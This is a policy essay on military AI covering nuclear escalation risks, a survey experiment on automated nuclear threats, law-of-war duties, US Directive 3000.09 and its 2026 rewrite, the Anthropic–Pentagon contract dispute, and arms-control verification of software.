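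Finding nearly all of a country's mobile launchers wouldn't be enough for an attacker. Suppose the country has 20, and the attacker has a 90% chance of finding and destroying each one. If the chances are independent, the attacker destroys all 20 only 12% of the time (0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12), and on average two survive. Even with a 99% chance for each, at least one would survive about 18% of the time. Horowitz adds that launchers move while the attacker's missiles are on their way, and that tracking submarines in real time would take advances in batteries and electronics as well as AI.

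A nervous government may not find these figures reassuring, because it doesn't know how good the enemy's software is. It might adopt launch on warning, which means firing before the enemy's missiles land, or authorise junior commanders to fire if they lose contact with the capital. Fear of a very fast defeat by conventional weapons could lead it to do the same. Either policy makes a false alarm more dangerous, even if the enemy never had the ability the government feared.

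### Worries in China

Chinese writers and officials have also raised some of these dangers. Scharre cites Chinese scholars, including Chen Hanghui of the Nanjing Army Command College, on a possible battlefield "singularity", the point at which combat moves too fast for human decisions. Chinese officials have said that AI, including drones, could lead to accidental war, especially without international norms. In their article on Maven, Zhang and Li warn that such a system can produce so much information that it overloads commanders and makes their decisions worse.

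Zhang and Li describe an American weakness, so their warning doesn't show that China would slow its own systems. Better evidence of a shared interest came in November 2024, when Xi Jinping and Joe Biden agreed that people, not AI, should control decisions about nuclear weapons.

### Would an automated threat be more believable?

Some governments may want less control because it could make their threats more convincing. A threat to start a nuclear war is hard to believe if carrying it out would destroy the country that made it. In the game of chicken, two drivers head towards each other and the first to swerve loses. If one driver visibly throws the steering wheel out of the window, the other has to swerve to avoid a crash.

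The Soviet Union built something close to this, known as Perimeter or Dead Hand. Once someone had switched it on, it monitored radiation, ground tremors and air pressure for signs of a nuclear explosion on Soviet soil. If it detected one and had no working link to the leadership, it passed the authority to launch to an officer in a protected bunker, who still had to act. Historians disagree about how the system worked and whether it was ever fully deployed.

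Schwartz and Horowitz tested whether full automation would make a threat more effective. They asked people in Britain to imagine that Russia had invaded Estonia in 2030 and that Putin had threatened to use at least one nuclear weapon if NATO attacked his forces there with missiles or aircraft. In one version, Putin decides whether to launch. In the other, an AI system will launch automatically if it detects a NATO attack, and Western intelligence agencies confirm that it is switched on.

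| | Public, September 2023 | Public, February 2024 | Members of Parliament, October 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 800 | About 1,060 | 117 |
| Automation made nuclear use seem more likely | Yes, by 12 points | Yes | No, about 39% in both versions |
| Automation reduced support for defying the threat | Yes | Not significantly | Yes, by about 9 points |
| Automation made an accident seem more likely | Yes, by 13 points | Yes | No |

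In the first survey, 20% of people strongly opposed defying the automated threat, compared with 11% for the ordinary one. The second survey left out a sentence saying that a computer, not Putin, would make the final decision. In that survey, the effect on support for defying the threat was not statistically significant.

Puzzlingly, the politicians were less willing to defy the automated threat, but they didn't think Russia was any more likely to carry it out. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the politicians were less sure of their estimates, or that they thought an unprecedented threat would be an easier excuse for backing down. Both explanations are plausible, but the experiment was designed to test a different one. Each politician also read both versions, which may have led some to look for a difference.

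Schwartz and Horowitz later wrote in War on the Rocks that automated threats "were more credible" in a study of politicians and the public, but this was true only of the public. The results still suggest that automation could give a reckless leader some advantage, though perhaps a smaller one in reality, where nobody would confirm that the system was on and Putin could be bluffing about having built it.

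If both sides automated their nuclear threats, the payoff of 2 in the earlier table would be far too high. With 0 in its place, for a likely nuclear war, and the 4 restored, a state does better by automating only if its rival is more than 50% likely to deliberate. Reassurance has the opposite effect here, because a state that proves it will hold back makes it safer for its rival to automate. A policy of openness that works well for drone patrols could therefore fail in a nuclear crisis with an aggressive enemy.

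### Could better information calm a crisis?

The same technology could give leaders more time. Suppose a missile takes 30 minutes to arrive and analysts need ten minutes to confirm the launch. If software cuts that to three, the president has 27 minutes to decide instead of 20. Horowitz thinks the extra time could let leaders think more carefully and reduce the pressure to respond hastily to a false warning. The benefit depends on the software being right and on nobody responding to the faster confirmation by firing sooner.

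Better information can also correct a false alarm. If satellite images show unusual activity at an enemy missile base, software might quickly match it to earlier exercises and find that the launchers are still in their garages. But accurate information calms a crisis only if the situation is less dangerous than leaders feared. If the launchers really are leaving, faster detection alarms leaders sooner.

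Another reason to doubt the worst predictions, according to Horowitz, is that armed forces want weapons that work and leaders want to control them. The United States, China, Britain and France have made some commitment to keep people in control of nuclear weapons. Russia, which has one of the two largest nuclear arsenals, has not. This is hard to reconcile with the theory that states with secure forces will be careful, unless Russian leaders feel less secure than one would expect from their arsenal.

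He concludes that nobody yet has the evidence to settle whether AI makes nuclear war more likely, and that the answer may change as the technology matures. People tend to trust a new system too much at first, then may trust it too little after it disappoints them, even when it has improved. If he is right, the early stage of adoption is the most dangerous, and a rule that puts each new model into use within 30 days would keep armed forces in that stage.

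## Which laws and controls keep human judgement in the decision?

The law of war makes people responsible for every attack, whatever software they used to plan it. But it doesn't set a minimum time for checking a target or a standard that the software must meet. The most detailed American rules cover autonomous weapons but not advisory systems. Most international commitments on military AI are unenforceable.

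### What the law asks of people who use software

The people who plan and approve an attack have a duty to take feasible precautions. The ICRC holds that they and their commanders cannot transfer this duty to a program, though a system like Maven can help them meet it.

What counts as feasible depends on what an attacker can do. A small force with no drones may have done everything feasible if it asked a scout to look at a building. An army whose software can compare ten years of satellite images in seconds has a much better check available, and its officers would struggle to justify skipping it. Good software can therefore raise the legal standard for the army that owns it. American officers have had more of these checks available since the changes to Maven after the Minab strike.

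The same duty includes taking enough time. The ICRC notes that armed forces already recognise "tactical patience", or deliberately slowing down, as a way to reduce civilian casualties. It recommends designing software so that users can challenge its output, compare it with another source and have time to think. But no treaty sets rules on review times, so if an officer approves a target after 20 seconds, a court has to decide whether a longer review was feasible in that case.

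### Who answers for a mistake?

A state is responsible for what its armed forces do. Suppose software labels a clinic as an ammunition depot, an analyst accepts the label, and a commander approves a strike that kills patients. If the strike broke the law, the state owes reparation and can't avoid it by blaming the company that wrote the software.

Convicting a person is much harder. The ICRC accepts that the way people interact with these systems may make individual criminal responsibility difficult to enforce. The analyst used a tool that superiors had ordered everyone to use. The commander saw a recommendation that an analyst had checked. The developer had no pictures of clinics in the training data, but didn't know where the army would use the model. All three may have been careless without the knowledge or intent that a war crimes conviction usually requires.

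Commanders can also be guilty if they fail to prevent or punish crimes by their subordinates, but that rule doesn't help a prosecutor here, because a program can't commit a crime and the analyst may not have committed one either. The prosecutor would have a better case against a commander who had read that the tool often failed in cities and ordered its use in a city anyway. To prove it, the prosecutor would need the test results and a record of who had seen them.

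### Does anyone have to review the software?

States that have joined Additional Protocol I must review every new "weapon, means or method of warfare" to decide whether the law would forbid its use. The United States has not joined, but it has reviewed its weapons as a matter of policy since 1974 (Wood and Hamilton, *Winning by the Rules*, 2026).

A missile needs a review. Maven does no damage itself, so a government can argue that it is no more a weapon than a map or a radio. One can also argue that a "method of warfare" includes how a force chooses its targets, and that software changes the method when it decides which few thousand of 100,000 vehicles an analyst looks at. This second argument is convincing for software that nominates targets, but not for software that orders spare parts. The treaty doesn't settle which software needs a review, and governments rarely publish the reviews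 they do.

An ordinary weapons review might also achieve little, because it assesses whether a weapon could be used lawfully, and a careful staff could use almost any advisory program lawfully. In the earlier example, 83% of the vehicle detector's alerts were correct on a road near the front, but only 16% were correct in a region full of civilian traffic. A useful review would approve such a tool for a particular area, kind of target and amount of human checking, and the approval would lapse if any of these changed.

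### Directive 3000.09

The main American policy is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which officials usually call Directive 3000.09. It requires that weapons with autonomous functions allow the people in charge of them to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment", but it does not define "appropriate".

The main distinction between semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons is who selects the target. If an operator sends a drone against a particular formation of enemy tanks, the drone is semi-autonomous, even if it steers itself for the last few miles. If the operator tells it to attack any tank of a certain model, the drone is autonomous, because the operator has chosen only a general class of target, not a specific group.

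Three senior officials must approve most US autonomous weapons before formal development, and three must also approve them before forces can use them. Both groups include the under secretary of defense for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. A later version may need both approvals again if its algorithms, targets or surroundings are substantially different.

| System | Does the directive apply? | Senior approval needed? |
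|---|---|---|
| Drone that attacks any tank of one model | Yes | Yes |
| Drone sent against one formation of tanks | Yes | No |
| Supervised gun that defends a crewed ship from missiles | Yes | No |
| Autonomous cyber weapon | No | No |
| Advisory software that isn't a weapon system | No | No |

Michael Horowitz, then the director of the Pentagon's emerging capabilities policy office, told reporters that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system" (Breaking Defense, 2023). Public debate often misses such details. Tan (2026) writes in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* that no one can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means.

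The last row of the table matters most for targeting software. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the chain of software from detection to strike should count as a weapon system in its own right. If the Pentagon agreed, Maven would have to meet the directive's standards for realistic testing, auditable data sources and screens that trained operators can readily understand.

But Maven still wouldn't need senior approval, because the directive classifies finding, cueing and prioritising targets as semi-autonomous functions, provided that an operator keeps control over which targets to engage. An officer who approves every target Maven suggests formally has that control. To close this gap, a new directive would need to define what the officer must know and do before an approval counts as selecting a target.

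### The rewrite

On 5 June 2026, Donald Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), in which he gave Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth 90 days to update the directive and ordered him to review it every year after that. The deadline was 3 September, but Wood and Hamilton were still using the 2023 text three weeks later, and the Pentagon does not appear to have published a replacement since.

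The memorandum orders agencies to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", but also to ensure that military AI is reliable, controllable and tested. EPIC, an American privacy organisation, objects in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum Removing Guardrails on AI* that agencies get little guidance on how to protect civil liberties. It also notes that Trump cancelled a Biden administration memorandum that had emphasised those liberties.

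A week after Trump signed the new directive, Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to Hegseth to ask how it would prevent attacks on American troops, including attacks that start with a recommendation from decision-support software (Gallego, 2026). He also warned that an enemy could trick a hastily fielded system into killing civilians in an allied country, so that the ally would close its bases to American forces.

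Since the directive is only a policy, a defence secretary can rewrite it without asking Congress. A statute would be harder to change. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, describes a draft defence bill that the Senate Armed Services Committee finished in June. It would:

- write the directive's review process into law and spell out what human supervision involves, including a way to stop the system
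- require systems to keep records of the data and logic behind target selection
- set up a central collection of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses
- forbid the use of AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon

The committee also urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of military AI, so the bill isn't an attempt to stop it. The House committee's version leaves much more to the Pentagon, and Liang thought it was uncertain whether the Senate's rules would get through Congress. The rules on keeping records and collecting failures would probably help most, because they would at least let investigators find out what the software had contributed, which outsiders couldn't establish after Minab and the strikes in Somalia.

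### Can anyone test the software in time?

Wood and Hamilton point out that a supplier may finish the next version of a learned system before the military has finished testing the current one. If a full test takes 90 days and a new version comes out every 30, the results will always be for a model that is three versions old. Small changes in training can alter a model's behaviour a lot, so the old results may not apply to the new model. Hegseth wants commercial models in use within 30 days of release, and a 90-day test would end two months after that deadline.

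Rare mistakes also take many test cases to rule out. Suppose testers want to be 95% confident that a tool mislabels fewer than one in 1,000 civilian buildings as military. If the tool makes no mistakes during the test, they need

n = ln(0.05) / ln(0.999) ≈ 3,000

civilian buildings. If it makes one mistake, they need about 4,700. Someone must also establish what each building really is. At half an hour each, 3,000 buildings take 1,500 hours, or about nine people working for a month. Testers can use the same buildings again for the next version, as long as the developers never see them, so most of this labour is a one-off cost. But a good score in Iranian towns would be weak evidence about Korean ones, and a new region would need a new set.

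The Pentagon may not have enough people for this. A Royal Australian Air Force summary relays experts' warnings of a shortage but gives no numbers. Liang offers firmer evidence, reporting that the Pentagon's 2027 budget request cuts funding for its operational test office by two-thirds, although the Senate bill would make that office responsible for checking that AI systems work against an adapting enemy. The same request includes $46 billion for AI computing. The White House did order standard test methods within 120 days, and asked for plans for an AI test range if Congress funds it.

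Wood and Hamilton propose placing legal and operational advisers inside defence companies, so that review runs alongside development instead of starting at the end. An adviser who notices in the first month that a drone can't recognise a surrendering soldier could save months of work on a design that would fail its review. However, the companies would decide when to ask for advice and whether to follow it. Someone independent still has to run the final review, although the advisers would make it easier to pass.

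### Anthropic and the Pentagon

A supplier can also limit how a military uses its software by putting conditions in the contract. Anthropic tried this in early 2026, when Claude was already part of Maven.

On 9 January, Hegseth ordered a policy requiring suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude in fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon rejected both limits on 27 February, according to Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026). It then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label for suppliers that the government considers a danger to its systems. Liang calls the Pentagon's actions against Anthropic unprecedented.

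The courts have disagreed about the designation. In August, a federal court in California ruled it unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September, a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation under a different law. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explains in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026) that the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, The Next Web reported in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (October 2026). The September ruling still stood in mid-November.

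Trump had meanwhile made the Pentagon's position general policy. Under the June memorandum, companies must not be able to disable a military AI system, block its use or materially change it without the government's approval. Agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate the memorandum's policies, but can grant exceptions of up to a year. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*, people largely see the rule on contracts as a response to the legal battle.

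The government's case rests on accountability and reliability. Voters can remove a president but not the head of a software company, and the White House stresses an "unbroken chain of command" from elected leaders to the troops. A crew under missile attack can't wait while a supplier's lawyers discuss whether the ship's defences count as autonomous. If each of five suppliers had its own list of forbidden uses, a commander would also have to know which model each system used.

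One argument for letting suppliers set limits is that a developer may know better than the buyer where its model fails, and companies can normally refuse to sell a product for a job it can't do safely. Another is that "any lawful use" is a weak limit when the law is unclear. Directive 3000.09 allows autonomous weapons that pass its reviews, and the official who demanded unrestricted use can rewrite the directive. Human Rights Watch took the rejection of Anthropic's limits as a sign that the Pentagon was unlikely to uphold meaningful safeguards.

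The government is right that no army should depend on a program that a company can switch off during a battle. But it could solve that problem by running a copy of the model on its own computers, which doesn't require permission to use the model for every possible purpose. It would be better for Congress to decide which uses to forbid than for a company to set limits by contract, because those limits last only until the buyer finds another supplier. The Pentagon soon recruited OpenAI and others.

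The dispute also had little to do with Claude's reported work in targeting, which was searching and summarising documents. The Pentagon could have accepted both of Anthropic's limits and kept using Claude in Maven.

### The United Nations and REAIM

No treaty specifically on autonomous weapons is in force. Governments have discussed these weapons at the UN in Geneva since 2014, under a treaty on conventional weapons. They work by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement. They gave their expert group until the treaty's review conference in November 2026 to draft elements of a possible agreement, and left open whether it would be binding.

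The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* describes a growing number of states and organisations that want to regulate or ban weapons that select and attack targets themselves. In December 2024 the UN General Assembly voted 166 to 3 for a resolution on them, but its resolutions aren't binding. The talks in Geneva are about the same weapons, so even a complete ban might not affect a system that recommends 1,000 targets a day to people who approve them all.

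A separate series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) does cover decision support. The Netherlands hosted the first in 2023, South Korea the second in 2024 and Spain the third in February 2026. Each produced a non-binding document. Reuters reported that 35 of the 85 countries at the Spanish summit signed its principles, and that the United States and China did not. The principles may still influence the armies of the countries that signed, but they give the two main rivals no reassurance about each other.

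### Promises about nuclear weapons

The United States and China have made one promise to each other about human control, and it covers only nuclear weapons. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to keep people in control of the use of these weapons, but the agreement was only a political statement that did not define control or provide for inspections.

According to Jensen and colleagues, seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said "in some form" that people will stay in control of nuclear use: the United States, Russia, China, Britain, France, India and Pakistan. The other two are Israel and North Korea. Horowitz does not credit Russia with such a commitment, presumably because he and Jensen's group differ on how firm a statement must be to count.

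All these promises concern the final decision. Suppose software wrongly reports that missiles are on their way, and a president with ten minutes to respond orders a launch. The president has still kept the promise, because a human made the decision. The Senate bill has the same gap. It would forbid AI from deciding on a launch but not from choosing targets for nuclear weapons. A separate bill from Senator Kirsten Gillibrand would prohibit that.

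A government can also drop its own rule quietly. In October 2024, guidance from the Biden administration told agencies not to use AI to remove people from decisions about nuclear use. Trump's memorandum rescinded that guidance and the Biden memorandum it accompanied, and the public text of Trump's memorandum doesn't mention nuclear weapons. American policy may still contain the rule, for example in the classified annex that Trump ordered, but other governments can't read that annex, so a rule there would do little to reassure them.

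### Why software is hard to inspect

Arms control has worked best when inspectors could measure something. Fujimoto and Benz cite a 1987 treaty that banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but allowed the SS-25, which looked the same from the outside. The two carried different warheads, so inspectors told them apart by using a detector to measure the neutrons they gave off.

Inspectors don't have to check every missile. Suppose a country hides banned missiles in 10 of its 200 silos, and inspectors open 20 silos at random. They have about a 66% chance of finding at least one banned missile, which may be enough to deter cheating. The country can't easily swap the ten missiles the night before an inspection, because satellites might see the lorries.

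The same inspection would fail with software. A technician could install an approved version on all 200 computers before the inspectors arrived and restore the unapproved one after they left. A digital fingerprint can prove that two files are identical, but not which file a computer was running last week. Governments would also refuse to let an enemy examine their targeting software, because anyone who knows how it finds launchers can learn to hide them.

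Even full access might not be enough for an inspector, who can read the rule that requires a person's approval, if programmers wrote one, but can't tell from a model's parameters how it will behave in a crisis. Fujimoto and Benz write that methods for interpreting models are not mature enough to produce evidence that all experts would accept. They cite two further differences from nuclear weapons: private companies lead the development of AI, and the technology changes so fast that a model may be obsolete before diplomats finish negotiating about it.

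### What could still work

Fujimoto and Benz suggest that it may be too early for formal limits and point to confidence-building measures, which reduce risk through openness and cooperation. For example, rivals could tell each other about tests of autonomous systems or compare their testing standards. Such measures are modest, but governments can start them without solving the problem of inspection.

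Hotlines are the most familiar example. Washington and Moscow set one up in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis. A hotline for incidents with military AI could let one government tell another that a drone had malfunctioned and that nobody had ordered an attack. This works only if the other government answers and believes the explanation. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. Even a government that answers may have doubts, since blaming the software would be a convenient excuse for a deliberate attack.

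Above all, a hotline call takes time. In the earlier example of two drone fleets in a strait, ten rounds of escalation took five minutes, barely enough time to bring an interpreter onto the line. For a hotline to help, the two sides would also need an agreement that slows the machines down. Each side could promise, for instance, that its software will never send more than ten drones towards the other side's fleet without an officer's approval.

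Rules about the number, distance and direction of drones are much easier to monitor than rules about code, because an enemy can count drones but can't see whether an officer approved their use. The United States and the Soviet Union made a similar agreement in 1972 on how their warships and aircraft should behave near each other. Such rules would remove some of the danger of drones operating without human control, but they would not prove that people were in control.

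For nuclear command, two governments could agree that every launch must include a physical step that no computer can perform, such as two officers turning keys. Each could show the other a sample of the equipment without revealing its software. A state could still build a second, secret launch system, so these inspections would be less reliable than counting missiles. But a computer that can start a nuclear war alone is of little use to a leader except to make a threat more convincing, and a secret one can't do that. Officers could still turn the keys because of a false alarm, so the agreement should also require confirmation from a separate kind of sensor, such as radar as well as satellites. That requirement would be almost impossible to inspect, so governments would have to adopt it mainly for their own safety.
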